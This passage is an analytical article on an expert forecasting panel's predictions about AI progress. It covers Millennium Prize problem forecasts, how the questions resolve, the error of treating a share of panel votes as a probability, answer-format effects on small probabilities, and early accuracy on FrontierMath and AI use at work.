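The table compares their median answers with a base rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, so the chance of at least one more within t years is 1 − e^(−0.04t).

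| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Base rate | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

For the two earlier deadlines, the experts' medians are close to the rate at which people had solved the problems without AI. But the experts disagreed a lot. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50%, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

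In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Both problems are on the question's list, so AI did what the question describes more than a year before the earliest deadline.

The question may still resolve as "no" for 2027. A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay institute by the deadline that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important and that the solvers probably could not have found the solution without AI.

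Many of the experts who gave low forecasts had thought about this delay. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so the earliest possible award for either solution is in late 2028. The question requires only a report of a solution, which the Clay institute could issue sooner. But the institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture. If the organizers waited for an award and the process took that long again, even the 2030 question would resolve as "no".

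The 10% for 2027 therefore combines beliefs about when AI will solve a problem and how long the solution will take to count under the rules. An expert who thought AI would very probably solve a problem in 2026 could still have been right to give a low number. A facilitator could separate the two beliefs by asking for the date of publication and the length of the delay.

The experts' written reasons show that many also underestimated AI's mathematical ability. Some who gave low forecasts doubted that current AI could produce the deep new ideas these problems need. One cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. Those who gave high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year and a half. That problem was later identified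 as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published its solution 20 months after his remark. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

### Asking what the panel will say

When no outside source can settle a question, the institute asks members to forecast what the panel itself will say later. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for AI in 2030. Members forecast what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the first version of Murphy and colleagues' report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

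Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference with an example, simplified slightly here. Suppose a member thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it does not. The average share she expects is

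0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

The institute scores these estimates by squared error, so her best answer is 35%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, because she thinks the lower share is more likely than not. An answer of 23% from someone with the same view of the panel would imply a belief that rapid progress had about a 5% chance.

Nobody knows how many members did this calculation. The scenario descriptions run to several pages, and one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question were about the scenario's probability. Titotal thinks many others probably did the same, which would make the published figure hard to interpret.

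The institute corrected the wording of the report but defended the question, because members can earn accuracy rewards for forecasting the panel's verdict, whereas nobody could score a direct question about whether progress had been "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, added that a member who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the others will say. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that the error does not undermine the rest of the report, but replied that one number cannot show both what a member believes about AI and what she believes about the panel. Titotal proposed asking for the member's own probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel that the institute can score.

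The spring 2026 AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree AGI exists. But the dates are still for that agreement, which could come years after AGI itself. If a system met the definition in 2047 and panelists argued about it for three years, the question would resolve in 2050.

Bouchard also criticised the choice of scenarios. The slow scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs lasting eight hours. Members who expected less progress had no lower option. The European inflation survey had the same problem at the top of its scale in 2022. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The scenario labels may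 also have suggested to all members what counts as slow.

The answer format matters even more for very small probabilities. Bouchard points to a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning. LEAP members type their probabilities, and the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. One chip out of 20 would represent 5%, about 60 times as much. Typing lets experts give such small probabilities, but the earlier survey suggests that their answers may depend heavily on how the institute asks the question.

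### Accuracy so far

The panel was much too cautious about mathematics. In mid-2025 the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Because a best score cannot fall, the 2030 outcome will be at least 19 points above the median forecast.

The forecast for AI use at work also looks too low, but the institute had given forecasters a baseline that was later revised. Most forecasters expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American working hours by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the figure was 5.7%. The survey had shown them a starting value of 2% for November 2024, from an early draft of a study. A later version of the study implied about 4.1%. Members had forecast a doubling, while actual use grew by about 40%. If they had seen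 the better figure and still expected a doubling, their forecast would have been about 8%, which is too high. Averaging the forecasts cannot remove this error, because all the forecasters were shown the same baseline.

Murphy and colleagues also looked at whether people's past accuracy was related to their views of AI. Among members of the public whose accuracy they had measured in earlier studies, the better forecasters gave slightly lower chances of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. Correlations across all questions were weak, at most 0.27. On the Millennium Prize question, giving better forecasters more weight would have moved the public's forecast slightly further from what AI went on to do.
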